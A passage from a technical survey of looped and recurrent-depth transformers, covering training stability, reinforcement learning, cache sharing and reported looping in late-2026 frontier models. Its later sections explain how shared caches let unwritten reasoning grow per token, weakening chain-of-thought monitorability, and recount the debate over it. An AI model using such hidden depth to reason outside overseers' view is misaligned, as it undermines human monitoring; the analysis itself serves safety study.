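The factor lies between 0 and 1 for any αᵢ and any positive Δᵢ that training produces. With Δᵢ = 1, for example, αᵢ = 0 gives a factor of 0.37 and αᵢ = −2.25 gives 0.90.

The guarantee covers only the linear part, so R could still make the state grow. Prairie and colleagues also needed to normalize e, which stopped sudden jumps in the loss late in training, after about 170,000 steps, and to draw a separate loop count for each text in a batch, so that every update covered many depths. A 140-million-parameter model diverged without the constraint on A. With that constraint alone, it reached a loss of 2.97 at eight loops but 8.99 at one loop. Separate loop counts lowered the one-loop loss to 3.38.

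The constraint also makes training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. A plain looped model trained successfully only at the lowest of the five rates tested, 0.0002. A version with normalized states also trained successfully at 0.0004, and Parcae did so at all five, up to 0.001.

Prairie and colleagues then compared Parcae with standard transformers that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. Core is a combined score over many benchmarks.

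| Parameters | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, standard | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 370 million | 15.8 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 13.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 12.0 | 11.4 | 25.5 | 28.4 |

The 770-million-parameter Parcae nearly matches a standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, closing 87.5% of the gap in Core score between standard models of those two sizes. This takes more computation because Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, for about 3.3 times as many layer applications as a standard model of its size.

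With the number of parameters fixed, the best average loop count grew as training compute to the power 0.40, and the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.78. Ten times the compute therefore requires about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. Looping improved Core scores once the compute budget was large for the model's size. At 140 million parameters and 10¹⁸ operations, the looped model scored slightly lower than the single-pass one (7.6 against 7.9), but at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a model with ten loops scored 16.2 against 15.0.

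A second law describes what happens when a finished model runs with different loop counts:

loss = floor + Z × exp(−z × T/μ)

T is the number of loops in use, μ is the average number during training, and Z and z are fitted constants. The improvement levels off near T = μ, so a developer who wants useful extra depth has to train with a higher μ. The model then needs more loops to reach a given quality.

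### Penalizing instability in the whole block

Parcae controls only the linear path through the loop. STARS, from Yang and colleagues, also covers attention and the MLPs. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the current state alters the state one loop later. If the Jacobian's spectral radius is below 1 where the state settles, small disturbances shrink from loop to loop.

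Calculating the eigenvalues of such a large matrix would be impractical, so STARS makes a rough estimate by multiplying the Jacobian by a vector, which doesn't require building the full matrix. It adds the square of this estimate to the training loss and combines the penalty with random loop counts. With this training, the small addition models reached 100% accuracy at every loop count tested.

The results for language models are weaker. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B on 400,000 mathematics problems, drawing between 1 and 16 loops. These are average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent:

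| Version | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro 1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS raises the peak and roughly halves the drop after it. But the model still does worse with eight loops than with four, even though eight is well within the range used in fine-tuning. One pass over 400,000 problems may be too little training to change behavior Ouro learned over trillions of tokens.

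### Which parts of the design matter

Huginn and Ouro differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what each design choice contributes. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned one design into the other step by step. Their looped models all have 730 million parameters, apply 112 layers per token and train on 336 billion tokens. The last row shows an unlooped model with 2.9 billion parameters. Scores are in percent.

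| Design | MATH500 | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stack looped, as in Ouro | 20.8 | 55.0 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 29.9 |
| Only the middle layers looped | 32.8 | 62.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 | 28.7 |
| Input also fed in on every loop | 29.2 | 59.5 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 34.2 |
| Random starting state added, as in Huginn | 27.4 | 60.7 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 32.3 |
| 112 separate layers, no loop | 47.6 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 42.1 |

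Separate opening and closing layers bring the largest gain in mathematics. The gain probably doesn't come from improved stability, because such layers made almost no difference to stability in Yang and colleagues' addition experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that the looped layers can specialize in refining the state when other layers encode the text and produce the prediction.

Feeding in the input helps most with programming and with BBH, where the answer depends on details in the prompt. It lowers the MATH500 score by 3.6 points, perhaps because it pulls the state back from intermediate results the model has already computed. The random starting state doesn't consistently help. But it is mainly meant to make the result independent of the starting point, and Huang and colleagues didn't test that or run more loops than in training. They also trained each design only once, so differences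 of a point or two could be chance.

The full Huginn design beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks, and on eight of the ten in mixture-of-experts models with 8 billion parameters. An unlooped model with 32 billion parameters and the same computation per token beat the larger Huginn-style model on seven tests. The gap was widest on TriviaQA, where the unlooped model scored 59.0% and the looped model 51.0%. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K (83.6% to 80.8%).

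### When later loops overwrite correct answers

Even if the state stays bounded, a later loop can replace a correct result with a wrong one. Li, Muhtar and colleagues call this "latent overthinking" in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026). Their evidence comes only from 7-million-parameter models that solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI visual puzzles.

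TRM, the small puzzle solver, solved 62.2% of very hard Sudoku puzzles after 468 layer applications but only 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of the longer run, it changed about a fifth of its correct entries to a wrong digit at least once. Almost 20% of the puzzles it had already solved were wrong again 36 updates later.

TRM passes each loop's output straight to the next loop. Li and colleagues' alternative, InfiLoop, takes only a partial step toward it:

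hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the new output and γₜ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the change applied to the state. A small learned component scores each output. If the score is high relative to those of earlier outputs, which count less as they get older, γₜ is close to 1. A low score leaves the old state mostly intact. This method stores only one extra vector and one extra number per position, however many loops the model runs.

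The scores tracked correctness, although the component was trained without correctness labels. On puzzles that took a while to solve, γₜ averaged about 0.40 during the search, jumped to 0.91 when the solution appeared and then returned to 0.56, the value that equal scores would give. InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the puzzles after 1,872 layer applications and 92.7% after 24,960. In the comparison with TRM, every puzzle InfiLoop had solved was still correct 36 updates later.

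But TRM doesn't always get worse with depth. Li and colleagues trained another copy with the original recipe, and it solved 73.6% in an ordinary run and 83.7% at 24,960 layer applications. How much extra depth hurts a model therefore depends on its training as well as its design.

Evidence from outside puzzle solving is thinner. In *SanSi* (2026), which describes a looped decision model, the second loop corrected 15.3% of the answers and made 6.8% wrong. Over eight loops, 20.0% of the answers changed from wrong to right and stayed right, while 6.5% changed from right to wrong and stayed wrong. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows one example of extra loops moving a prediction away from the correct token. Ouro's decline beyond four loops could have the same cause, or its state may drift to values its output step was never trained on.

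### Giving every loop a training signal

A looped model can also stop using its later loops. Ouro's training minimizes the sum of pₜ × lossₜ, where pₜ is the exit gate's probability of stopping after loop t. If the gate puts nearly all the probability on the first loop early in training, the later loops get almost no training signal and don't improve, so stopping early still gives the lowest loss.

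*Closing the Loop* reproduced this collapse in models with 1.4 billion parameters. The overall loss looked normal throughout, so developers have to monitor the gate itself. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps prevented the collapse, and a stronger penalty for concentrating the probability on one loop let the gate recover if it did collapse. With both changes, a single pretraining run and one further stage replaced Ouro's five stages.

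Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Ouro's developers reported that it brought no significant gain over their fine-tuned models. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the standard method, GRPO, for rewarding only the last loop. GRPO gives each attempt at a problem an advantage, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training then changes the probability of each token in proportion to this advantage:

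change ∝ advantage × gradient of log P₄(token)

P₄ is the probability after Ouro's fourth and last loop. The first three loops get a signal only indirectly, by backpropagation through the fourth. Williams and Tureci's method, RLTT, applies the output step after every loop and replaces log P₄ with a weighted sum:

w₁ log P₁ + w₂ log P₂ + w₃ log P₃ + w₄ log P₄

The weights add up to 1 and come from the exit gate, though other choices worked about as well. Each loop now gets direct credit for favoring the tokens of a correct answer. Williams and Tureci trained Ouro's Thinking models with both methods on the same mathematics problems. The averages cover five mathematics tests, and all scores are in percent.

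| Training | 1.4B, MATH-500 | 1.4B, average | 2.6B, MATH-500 | 2.6B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 39.6 | 75.6 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 77.4 | 41.7 | 79.0 | 42.5 |
| RLTT | 81.2 | 46.0 | 86.0 | 51.2 |

GRPO also improved the averages by two to four points, so reinforcement learning had not failed entirely on looped models. An earlier method, LSRL (2025), raised Huginn's GSM8K score by about four points by rewarding individual loops, but it needed a separate language model to grade them.

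Much of RLTT's advantage probably comes from shorter answers. The tests allowed at most 3,072 tokens, and models trained with GRPO often ran out before finishing. On GPQA, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, RLTT raised the larger model's score from 18.7% to 38.4%. ByteDance measured 52.7% for the same starting model in its own tests, so the low starting score reflects the test conditions more than a lack of knowledge. Williams and Tureci themselves describe the main benefit as using fewer tokens.

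RLTT has to store the probabilities from every loop, which halved the number of tokens each chip could process at once. Training still took 10% less time than with GRPO because the answers were shorter.

*Closing the Loop* tried RLTT on its own models, with mixed results. RLTT added twelve points on GSM8K to an early version that solved about 30% of its training problems, but nothing on MATH to a version that already solved about three quarters. In a larger run, the rewards also adjusted the exit gate, pushing it toward earlier loops. The gain from RLTT may therefore depend on how much the model still has to learn and on which loops get credit.

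### Converting finished models

Developers can train a looped model with much less compute by starting from an ordinary trained model. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to the same hidden state, so a late layer's output can be used as input to an earlier layer with some adjustment.

McLeish and colleagues converted three models with about a billion parameters each. One of them, TinyLlama, has 22 layers. They kept the first four as opening layers, removed the next six, looped the following eight and used the last four as closing layers. They combined the state with the input as Huginn does. They started training with a low average number of loops and gradually raised it, which lowered the loss for a given amount of compute.

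A looped model needs much less training text if it starts from trained weights. McLeish and colleagues trained one looped model from Llama's layers and another from random weights, each on 120 billion tokens. They extrapolated the two loss curves and estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. Converted models also did better on mathematics than the original models did after further training with the same compute.

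Removing layers damages general language ability, however, so the converted model first needs "healing" on ordinary web text. Without healing, a looped TinyLlama trained on a mixture that included specialized data scored 52.7% on ARC-Easy, against 61.2% for the unlooped version. After 26 billion tokens of healing, the looped version scored 65.2% against 62.5% on ARC-Easy, and 51.2% against 45.2% on GSM8K. To reach these higher scores, it ran 32 loops, which required 264 layer applications per token instead of 22.

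These gains don't appear in every test. Yang and colleagues gave the converted Llama model GSM8K problems without a worked example, and its score fell slightly, from 15.0% with two loops to 13.0% with eight. McLeish and colleagues had included one worked example. They list using more loops than in training as an unsolved problem.

*Closing the Loop* converted Qwen3-1.7B without removing any layers, using less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. When the researchers simply repeated the whole stack, the second and third passes predicted text worse than the first. Mixing the original token embedding back in before each repeat fixed this with only one new parameter, the mixing weight. The third pass still added almost nothing, so they used two. On most benchmarks, the converted model beat the original model trained further on the same data.

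Converting a pretrained model can also require training very few weights. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, froze the original weights of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and trained 6 million new ones. The model learned to do one step of a task per loop and did almost as well as a version with 180 million trained parameters (83.8% against 84.0%). Accuracy stayed at 70% or above up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth covered by training.

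Conversions fail most often because the model is trained on too little text. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, every successful conversion of a general language model so far has used tens of billions of tokens. They trained their own loops on far less, and the loops did not help the larger models even when the comparison ignored the extra computation. Adding a loop to a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason lowered its average score from 60.3% to 51.0%.

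### Looping without any training

In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat a few middle layers of a finished model without changing its weights. Simply running these layers twice usually makes the model worse. If g is the repeated group of layers, one pass changes the state from x to g(x), and the later layers learned to work with a change of about that size. A second full pass moves the state too far for them to process well.

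Chen and colleagues therefore divide the change into K smaller steps, each of which moves the state by

(g(x) − x)/K

With K = 2, the layers run twice, but each run moves the state only half as far. The method then averages the result with the output of one normal pass. This improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and most other gains were smaller. The small steps are meant to reach the same endpoint as the original pass, so running the layers again refines one step of the computation without advancing it.

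The number of repeated layers has to be small. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four layers raised the average score on 16 tests by 0.6 points, while repeating six lowered it by 0.8. Repeating all 28 cut it from about 55.5% to 27.8%.

Mixture-of-experts models need particular care because a slightly different state on the second pass can send a token to different experts. Chen and colleagues got better results on most tests by repeating each layer separately with the same experts before moving on to the next. But Huang and colleagues found that models trained with loops from the start lost accuracy on all six tests when every later loop had to use the experts chosen in the first, so those models had learned to use different experts on different passes.

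## Parallel training, decoding speed and cache memory

A latent design can train stably and still be too slow to use. Chips are fast when they do many calculations at once, but the steps in a long dependent chain must run one after another.

### Layer steps in sequence

In training, an ordinary model processes all positions at once, one layer after another. If the model loops its whole stack twice, the second loop needs only what the first loop produced at the current and earlier positions, and all of that is ready when the first loop ends. With full hidden-state feedback, layer 1 can't start on a token until the last layer has finished with the token before it, so the model has to take the positions one at a time. For a model with 80 layers and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives:

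| Design | Layer steps in sequence | Positions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 8,192 |
| Looped twice | 2 × 80 = 160 | 8,192 |
| Full hidden-state feedback | 8,192 × 80 = 655,360 | 1 |

The feedback model does hardly any more arithmetic than the ordinary one, but it splits the work into 8,192 times as many sequential steps. If each layer step takes at least 20 microseconds, however little work it contains, a forward pass takes at least 1.6 milliseconds in the ordinary model and 13 seconds with full feedback. Over 500,000 updates, the minimum time for forward passes alone is 13 minutes for the ordinary model and 76 days with full feedback. Backpropagation must then go through the same steps in reverse.

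Developers can keep chips busy by processing many texts at once, but this doesn't shorten the chain of sequential steps. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) discusses this limit ("neuralese" is an informal term for long reasoning in hidden states). Training runs rarely last more than six months, so slower updates mean fewer updates per run. Adding more texts to each update makes up for this only up to a certain batch size, after which the benefit drops sharply.

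Zhang runs the Recurrent Looped Transformer's 48-layer decoder token by token even in pretraining, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 393,216 sequential layer steps.

### Approximating feedback in parallel

Other designs use Jacobi iteration, which starts with estimates of the hidden states and then corrects them. The model first processes the whole text without feedback. In each later pass, every token receives the previous token's final hidden state from the pass before. Each pass is as parallel as an ordinary forward pass.

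*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) shows that pass *k* gives exactly the right result for the first *k* tokens. The first token has no predecessor, so one pass is enough. The second token receives a correct state in the second pass, the third in the third, and so on. Guaranteeing exact results for all 8,192 tokens would therefore take 8,192 passes, or 655,360 layer steps again. In practice the guesses improve much faster, and the researchers found that a third training pass added almost no benefit over two.

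*The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds feedback to already trained models, uses six passes and backpropagates through the last two. In an 80-layer model, six passes take 480 layer steps. The paper reports that models trained with few passes did well at that number but got worse as more passes brought them closer to the exact recurrence, which they use to generate text. The right number of passes seems to depend on the design.

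Newton's method makes better guesses by estimating how each state would change if the previous one changed. This makes the recurrence linear, so a program can merge the updates in pairs, as with Mamba, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 tokens. According to *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), repeating this always reaches the exact result, in at most as many iterations as there are tokens. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that, when each state depends only on the one before it, Jacobi iteration is the same method with the estimated effect set to zero. How fast the method converges depends on how accurate the estimate is. However, a full estimate takes a lot of computation and memory in a language model, because for a hidden state of 8,192 numbers it is a matrix with 67 million entries at every token.

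Approximate training also limits what the model can learn from feedback. With six passes, a chain of computation in training has at most 480 layers, but when the model generates text, the chain grows by 80 layers with every token. This training can't directly reward a calculation that needs more than 480 layers.

### Running different loops at once

A model generates text one token at a time, with or without looping. Much of that time is spent loading weights and cached keys and values from memory, rather than on arithmetic. A second loop loads the weights again, which nearly doubles the time per token. If each loop stores its own keys and values, the cache also doubles in size.

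ByteDance's *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) describes a looped model that avoids most of this added decoding time. In an ordinary looped model, the second loop for a token starts from the first loop's result for the same token. In the Parallel Loop Transformer, it starts from the first loop's result for the *previous* token, added to the current token's embedding. The third loop likewise starts from the previous token's second loop. All these inputs are ready as soon as a new token arrives, so the chip can run the three loops together and load the weights once. The drawback is that the newest token goes through the layers only once before it affects the next prediction, and the chain of three loops behind that prediction begins two tokens earlier.

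To save memory, the later loops read the first loop's keys and values for the whole text. They keep their own only for the latest 64 tokens, and a learned gate mixes the two sources. ByteDance added these changes one at a time to a mixture-of-experts model that uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters per token. The times are for four texts at once, each with a prompt of 5,000 tokens.

| Version | Average score (%) | Milliseconds per token | Cache (MB) |
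|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 34.7 | 4.8 | 280 |
| Two loops | 39.7 | 9.4 | 560 |
| Two loops, run together | 39.6 | 5.9 | 560 |
| The same, with the first loop's cache shared | 36.2 | 4.8 | 280 |
| The same, with the 64-token window | 39.7 | 4.9 | 284 |
| Three loops, with all the changes | 40.8 | 5.0 | 287 |

Sharing the cache alone loses most of the second loop's gain, and adding the short window restores it. With 64 texts at once, the two-loop version took 11.3 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.9 without a loop and 21.4 with ordinary looping. Running the loops together helps when memory is the bottleneck, but two loops still double the arithmetic, and in training they still run one after another.

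ByteDance also compared a standard model with 60 billion parameters to a Parallel Loop Transformer with 40 billion, which had two thirds as many layers and ran them twice. The looped model took about 30% less time per token, and its average score was close to the standard model's (62.6% to 62.1%). It did better on MMLU (77.3% to 75.1%) but worse on BBH (66.7% to 70.9%) and MATH (43.5% to 48.6%). This is the reverse of the usual finding that loops help more with reasoning than with knowledge.

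The shift by one token makes the training procedure much like Jacobi iteration. The difference is that the Parallel Loop Transformer uses the same small number of passes when generating text as it does in training, so the two procedures match. The depth is still at most the number of loops times the number of layers.

### Sharing the cache between loops

Loops can share a cache in two main ways. They can all read what the first loop stored or all read what the last one stored. Reading the first loop's entries usually requires training the model that way. *LoopKV* (2026) cites a pretraining method in which only the first loop writes to the cache. This method cut the memory needed for context by 76% to 79%.

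Some models can read the last loop's entries without any retraining. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, tested this on several looped models, using the combined Core score:

| Model | Separate caches | Last loop's cache shared |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn 3.5B | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Parcae 370M | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 28.8 | 21.4 |
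| Ouro 1.4B | 54.6 | 25.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 59.8 | 26.6 |

They argue that sharing works if the hidden state settles. The keys and values are computed from that state, so once it stops changing, the last loop's entries are close to those of the loops just before it. Ouro's state keeps drifting, and its scores collapse with sharing. Prairie and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in whether the loop count was fixed or random during training. Sharing raised perplexity by 2.84 with a fixed count and by 0.01 with a random one.

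Sharing a cache between loops can fail even when the state settles. The released Parcae 1.3B was also trained with random loop counts, but sharing makes its state settle in the wrong place. Prairie and colleagues traced the fault to the first layer of the first loop. Keeping a separate cache for that layer alone brought perplexity back from about 17,000 to 10.8, the value without sharing. They also added a short training stage called BeNice! to teach the first loop to work with the last loop's entries. In a simulated server with little memory and long texts, sharing then increased the number of tokens processed per second by up to 23.6%.

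*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Huginn-style models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. These models have four layers and run the middle two five times, so each token takes 12 layer applications. Separate caches would hold 12 sets of keys and values, while sharing each layer's cache across loops reduces this to four. In the largest model, sharing cut the GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2% when training had always used five loops. When training varied the loop count and learned which counts to favor, the score fell only from 50.4% to 47.9%.

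That looped model averaged 60.0% on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. An unlooped model with 12 separate layers did slightly better, at 61.5%, but needs about three times as many parameters and a cache three times as large. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

### How a shared cache removes the depth bound

The two ways of sharing have opposite effects on opaque serial depth. If later loops read what the first loop stored, information still moves only from earlier loops to later ones. If the first loop reads what a later loop stored, the computation can continue from one token to the next without passing through the text.

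Huginn's scheme is of the second kind, because its later loops overwrite the cache slots of earlier ones. Geiping and colleagues report that this causes no loss on GSM8K or on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. With ten loops and five slots, the path runs as follows:

1. At the first token, loops 1 to 5 fill slots 1 to 5. Loop 6 then overwrites slot 1 with keys and values computed from a state that has already been through five loops.
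2. The model samples the second token, and loop 1 begins to process it. Loop 1 attends to the first token by reading slot 1, which now holds loop 6's entries.
3. The result of five loops at the first token is now part of the second token's hidden state, although that token has only just entered loop 1. Five loops later, loop 6 stores an updated result in the second token's slot 1.
4. Loop 1 reads this slot when it processes the third token. The result has now been through ten loops, and each further token adds five more.

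Huginn has four layers in its loop. With ten loops and separate caches, no path can be longer than 2 + 4 × 10 + 2 = 44 layers, however long the text. With five slots, the path can grow by 5 × 4 = 20 layers per token, reaching about 20,000 layers after 1,000 tokens.

Keeping only the last loop's cache entries lengthens the path further. Loop 1 then reads from loop 10, so each token adds nine loops, or 36 layers, to the path. In the model from *Part II*, which has five loops of two layers, each token adds eight layers. The partial repair for Parcae doesn't restore the bound either, because every layer of loop 1 except the first still reads the last loop's entries.

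A model with a long path doesn't necessarily use it. In the models that Huang and colleagues trained with varying loop counts, sharing a cache across loops raised perplexity by at most 0.85% compared with separate caches. The long path doesn't exist with separate caches, so these models can't depend on it much. They also couldn't have learned to use it, because in parallel training each loop reads what the same loop produced at earlier positions. The path appears only when the model generates text with a shared cache.

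Reinforcement learning could change this, because it rewards a model for text it wrote itself. If the model writes with a shared cache, training could favor attempts that use the long path well. Huang and colleagues used separate caches in their reinforcement learning experiments, so their results don't test this. Developers who want to save memory and keep the bound can share the first loop's entries instead, as ByteDance did.

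### Faster prompts and cheaper updates

Before a model starts writing, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once. Arithmetic therefore usually limits the speed of this step, and each extra loop delays the first word.

If the model needs only the last loop's keys and values, it can get them without running every loop. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the five loops used to process the prompt. They trained a two-layer network, the "student", to predict the state that five loops would produce, then ran one real loop on its prediction to fill the cache. The table shows results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, which used five loops to generate text in every case. The times are for eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

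| Prompt processing | Milliseconds | Average of seven tests (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five loops | 1,482 | 60.0 | 47.9 |
| Three loops | 1,056 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| Two loops | 849 | 55.0 | 33.1 |
| Student and one loop | 830 | 55.5 | 32.9 |

The student makes prompt processing 1.79 times as fast, but it is hardly better than stopping after two loops, and it loses a lot of accuracy on GSM8K. Stopping after three loops saves less time but keeps most of the accuracy. With a smaller model that uses 25 loops, the student is 5.4 times as fast, but the GSM8K score drops from 21.4% to 4.3%.

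A similar shortcut worked better in reinforcement learning. Normally a looped model runs all its loops to write its attempts, then runs them again to calculate how the weights should change. Huang and colleagues instead saved the final states from the first run. For each update they ran one loop from the saved states and passed the training signal back through that loop several times, to approximate passing it back through all the loops. This cut that part of an update from 2.77 to 1.39 seconds. The GSM8K score rose from 40.6% before training to 61.7%. The full calculation reached 63.2%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

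The total saving is smaller because these times leave out the writing, which took most of the training time. If writing takes 70% of the time, halving the time for everything else shortens training by 15%.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

The importance of parallel training depends on how developers divide their compute between pretraining and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Arike argues that designs with hidden-state feedback become more practical as post-training's share grows. AI companies once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. When xAI announced Grok 4 in 2025, it seemed to imply that the two were about equal for that model.

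In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts token by token, whatever its design. Because each update changes the model, the trainers also have to keep generating new attempts, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. An ordinary 80-layer model that writes 8,192 tokens already runs 655,360 layer steps in sequence, and feedback adds none:

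| Design | Steps to write the attempt | Steps to process it again for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 655,360 | 80 |
| Looped twice | 1,310,720 | 160 |
| Full hidden-state feedback | 655,360 | 655,360 |

The last column shows a gap in the argument, because a model with feedback has to go through the tokens of its finished attempt in order again to calculate the update, whereas an ordinary model can process them in parallel. Zhang's design makes this sequential pass with the current weights over the whole history, including the prompt. Six Jacobi passes would reduce the number of steps to 480, but the result would be approximate. In principle, trainers could also save the hidden states while the model writes and feed them all in at once, but the training signal wouldn't reach back through the saved states.

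Generating answers takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning when the answers are long. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at 70% for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and it grows with their length. But reinforcement learning can still be a fairly small part of total training compute. In the full training pipeline described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), it took about 1.4 million GPU hours, or 17% of compute, not counting the compute used to generate training data in advance. If 70% of that went into generating answers, only about 12% of the total was work that every design has to do in sequence.

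The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may also depend on the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that for a model with 20 million parameters, this share rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. For larger models, more pretraining was sometimes a better use of the compute, judged by whether at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

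Arike's argument is therefore strongest for models that get feedback after pretraining. A developer can pretrain an ordinary transformer in parallel, add feedback with a few approximate passes, as in *The Temporal Residual*, and then use reinforcement learning. Arike's main objection is that retraining a model that already reasons in words may cost more than latent reasoning saves.

As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, more of that compute goes into generating text, which makes feedback more attractive relative to looping. Looping keeps pretraining parallel, but two full loops double the number of sequential steps needed to generate each attempt, unless the model runs the loops in parallel, as the Parallel Loop Transformer does. Feedback makes pretraining much less efficient but adds almost no delay to generation. Unlike looping, it also lets the computation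 that the model doesn't write out as text grow with the length of the text.

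## GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.4: loops in frontier models

Looping has spread from research papers and small open models to two large commercial models from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Z.ai's GLM-5.4. Z.ai has published the layout of its loop. The claim that Astra loops rests on an anonymous source, and OpenAI has said little about it.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on September 1, 2026, about two days before OpenAI released the model. Its source, a person "with knowledge of Astra's development" (quoted in Hashim), said that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which Arike posted on September 2, the article also said that the design resembles Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting its use of recurrence to keep the chain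 of thought legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He blamed "confused reporting" and gave one technical detail, that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Micah Carroll soon made similar statements, as did Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more, OpenAI referred it to the same post.

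Later accounts disagree about whether this amounts to a confirmation. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats the loop as a fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use. But the passages Kahn quotes from Pachocki don't mention a loop. Raschka, writing after the release, found no official confirmation but thinks it highly likely that Astra loops. Raschka also notes, however, that Pachocki's figure would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4. A commenter on *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* recalls OpenAI statements suggesting that there is no recurrence, but doesn't cite any. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised further details of the architecture, but none of these accounts contains them, so the loop remains plausible but unconfirmed by OpenAI.

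Astra's behavior also doesn't settle whether it uses a loop. It needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, as one might expect if it did more computation per token. But Raschka points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and nobody attributes that difference to a loop. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they tend to use fewer tokens.

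### What "within a factor of two" allows

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into a depth. If GPT-4 had 96 layers, like GPT-3, the limit would be 192 layer applications per token. Ouro 2.6B reaches that number with four loops. Huginn uses only 132 for 32 loops, because its loop contains four layers. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about the loop count from a limit on total depth unless they also know how much of the model repeats.

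Arike guesses that Astra has three to four loops. The guess assumes that a single pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but not less than half as deep. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has 100 layers and Astra has 60. If Astra loops its whole stack, three loops make 180 layer applications, and a fourth would exceed the limit of 200. If it loops only its middle 20 layers, eight loops fit:

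40 + 8 × 20 = 200

Pachocki's wording also doesn't specify what the "computation graph" includes. It could mean the layers that run for one token, or the longest path through the whole answer that avoids written text. The two are the same in an ordinary transformer, but not in a looped model whose early loops read cache entries from later loops. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way, but if it did, the first reading would leave out a path that grows with every token.

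Finally, the statement covers OpenAI's "present" models. It is not a promise about later ones.

### The dispute over the dial

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had called the news, if true, possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki's figure resolved only part of this concern. Greenblatt welcomed the openness but replied that Astra might have a configurable "dial", which OpenAI had set to a low depth and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth and get correspondingly better results, perhaps after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, and whether Astra is far above the trend in what it can work out without writing out its reasoning. He also asked whether the design makes depth more natural to scale up in the next training run than other quantities, such as width.

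Others were less alarmed. Arike cites a commentator called thebes, who argues that a model's total depth matters much more for monitoring than how the model reaches it. A model that runs 32 layers twice is as deep as one that runs 64 layers once. Arike guesses that the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute. A reader of the post who has worked with Huginn expects a looped model to be easier to interpret than a standard model of the same depth, but harder than one with the same number of parameters.

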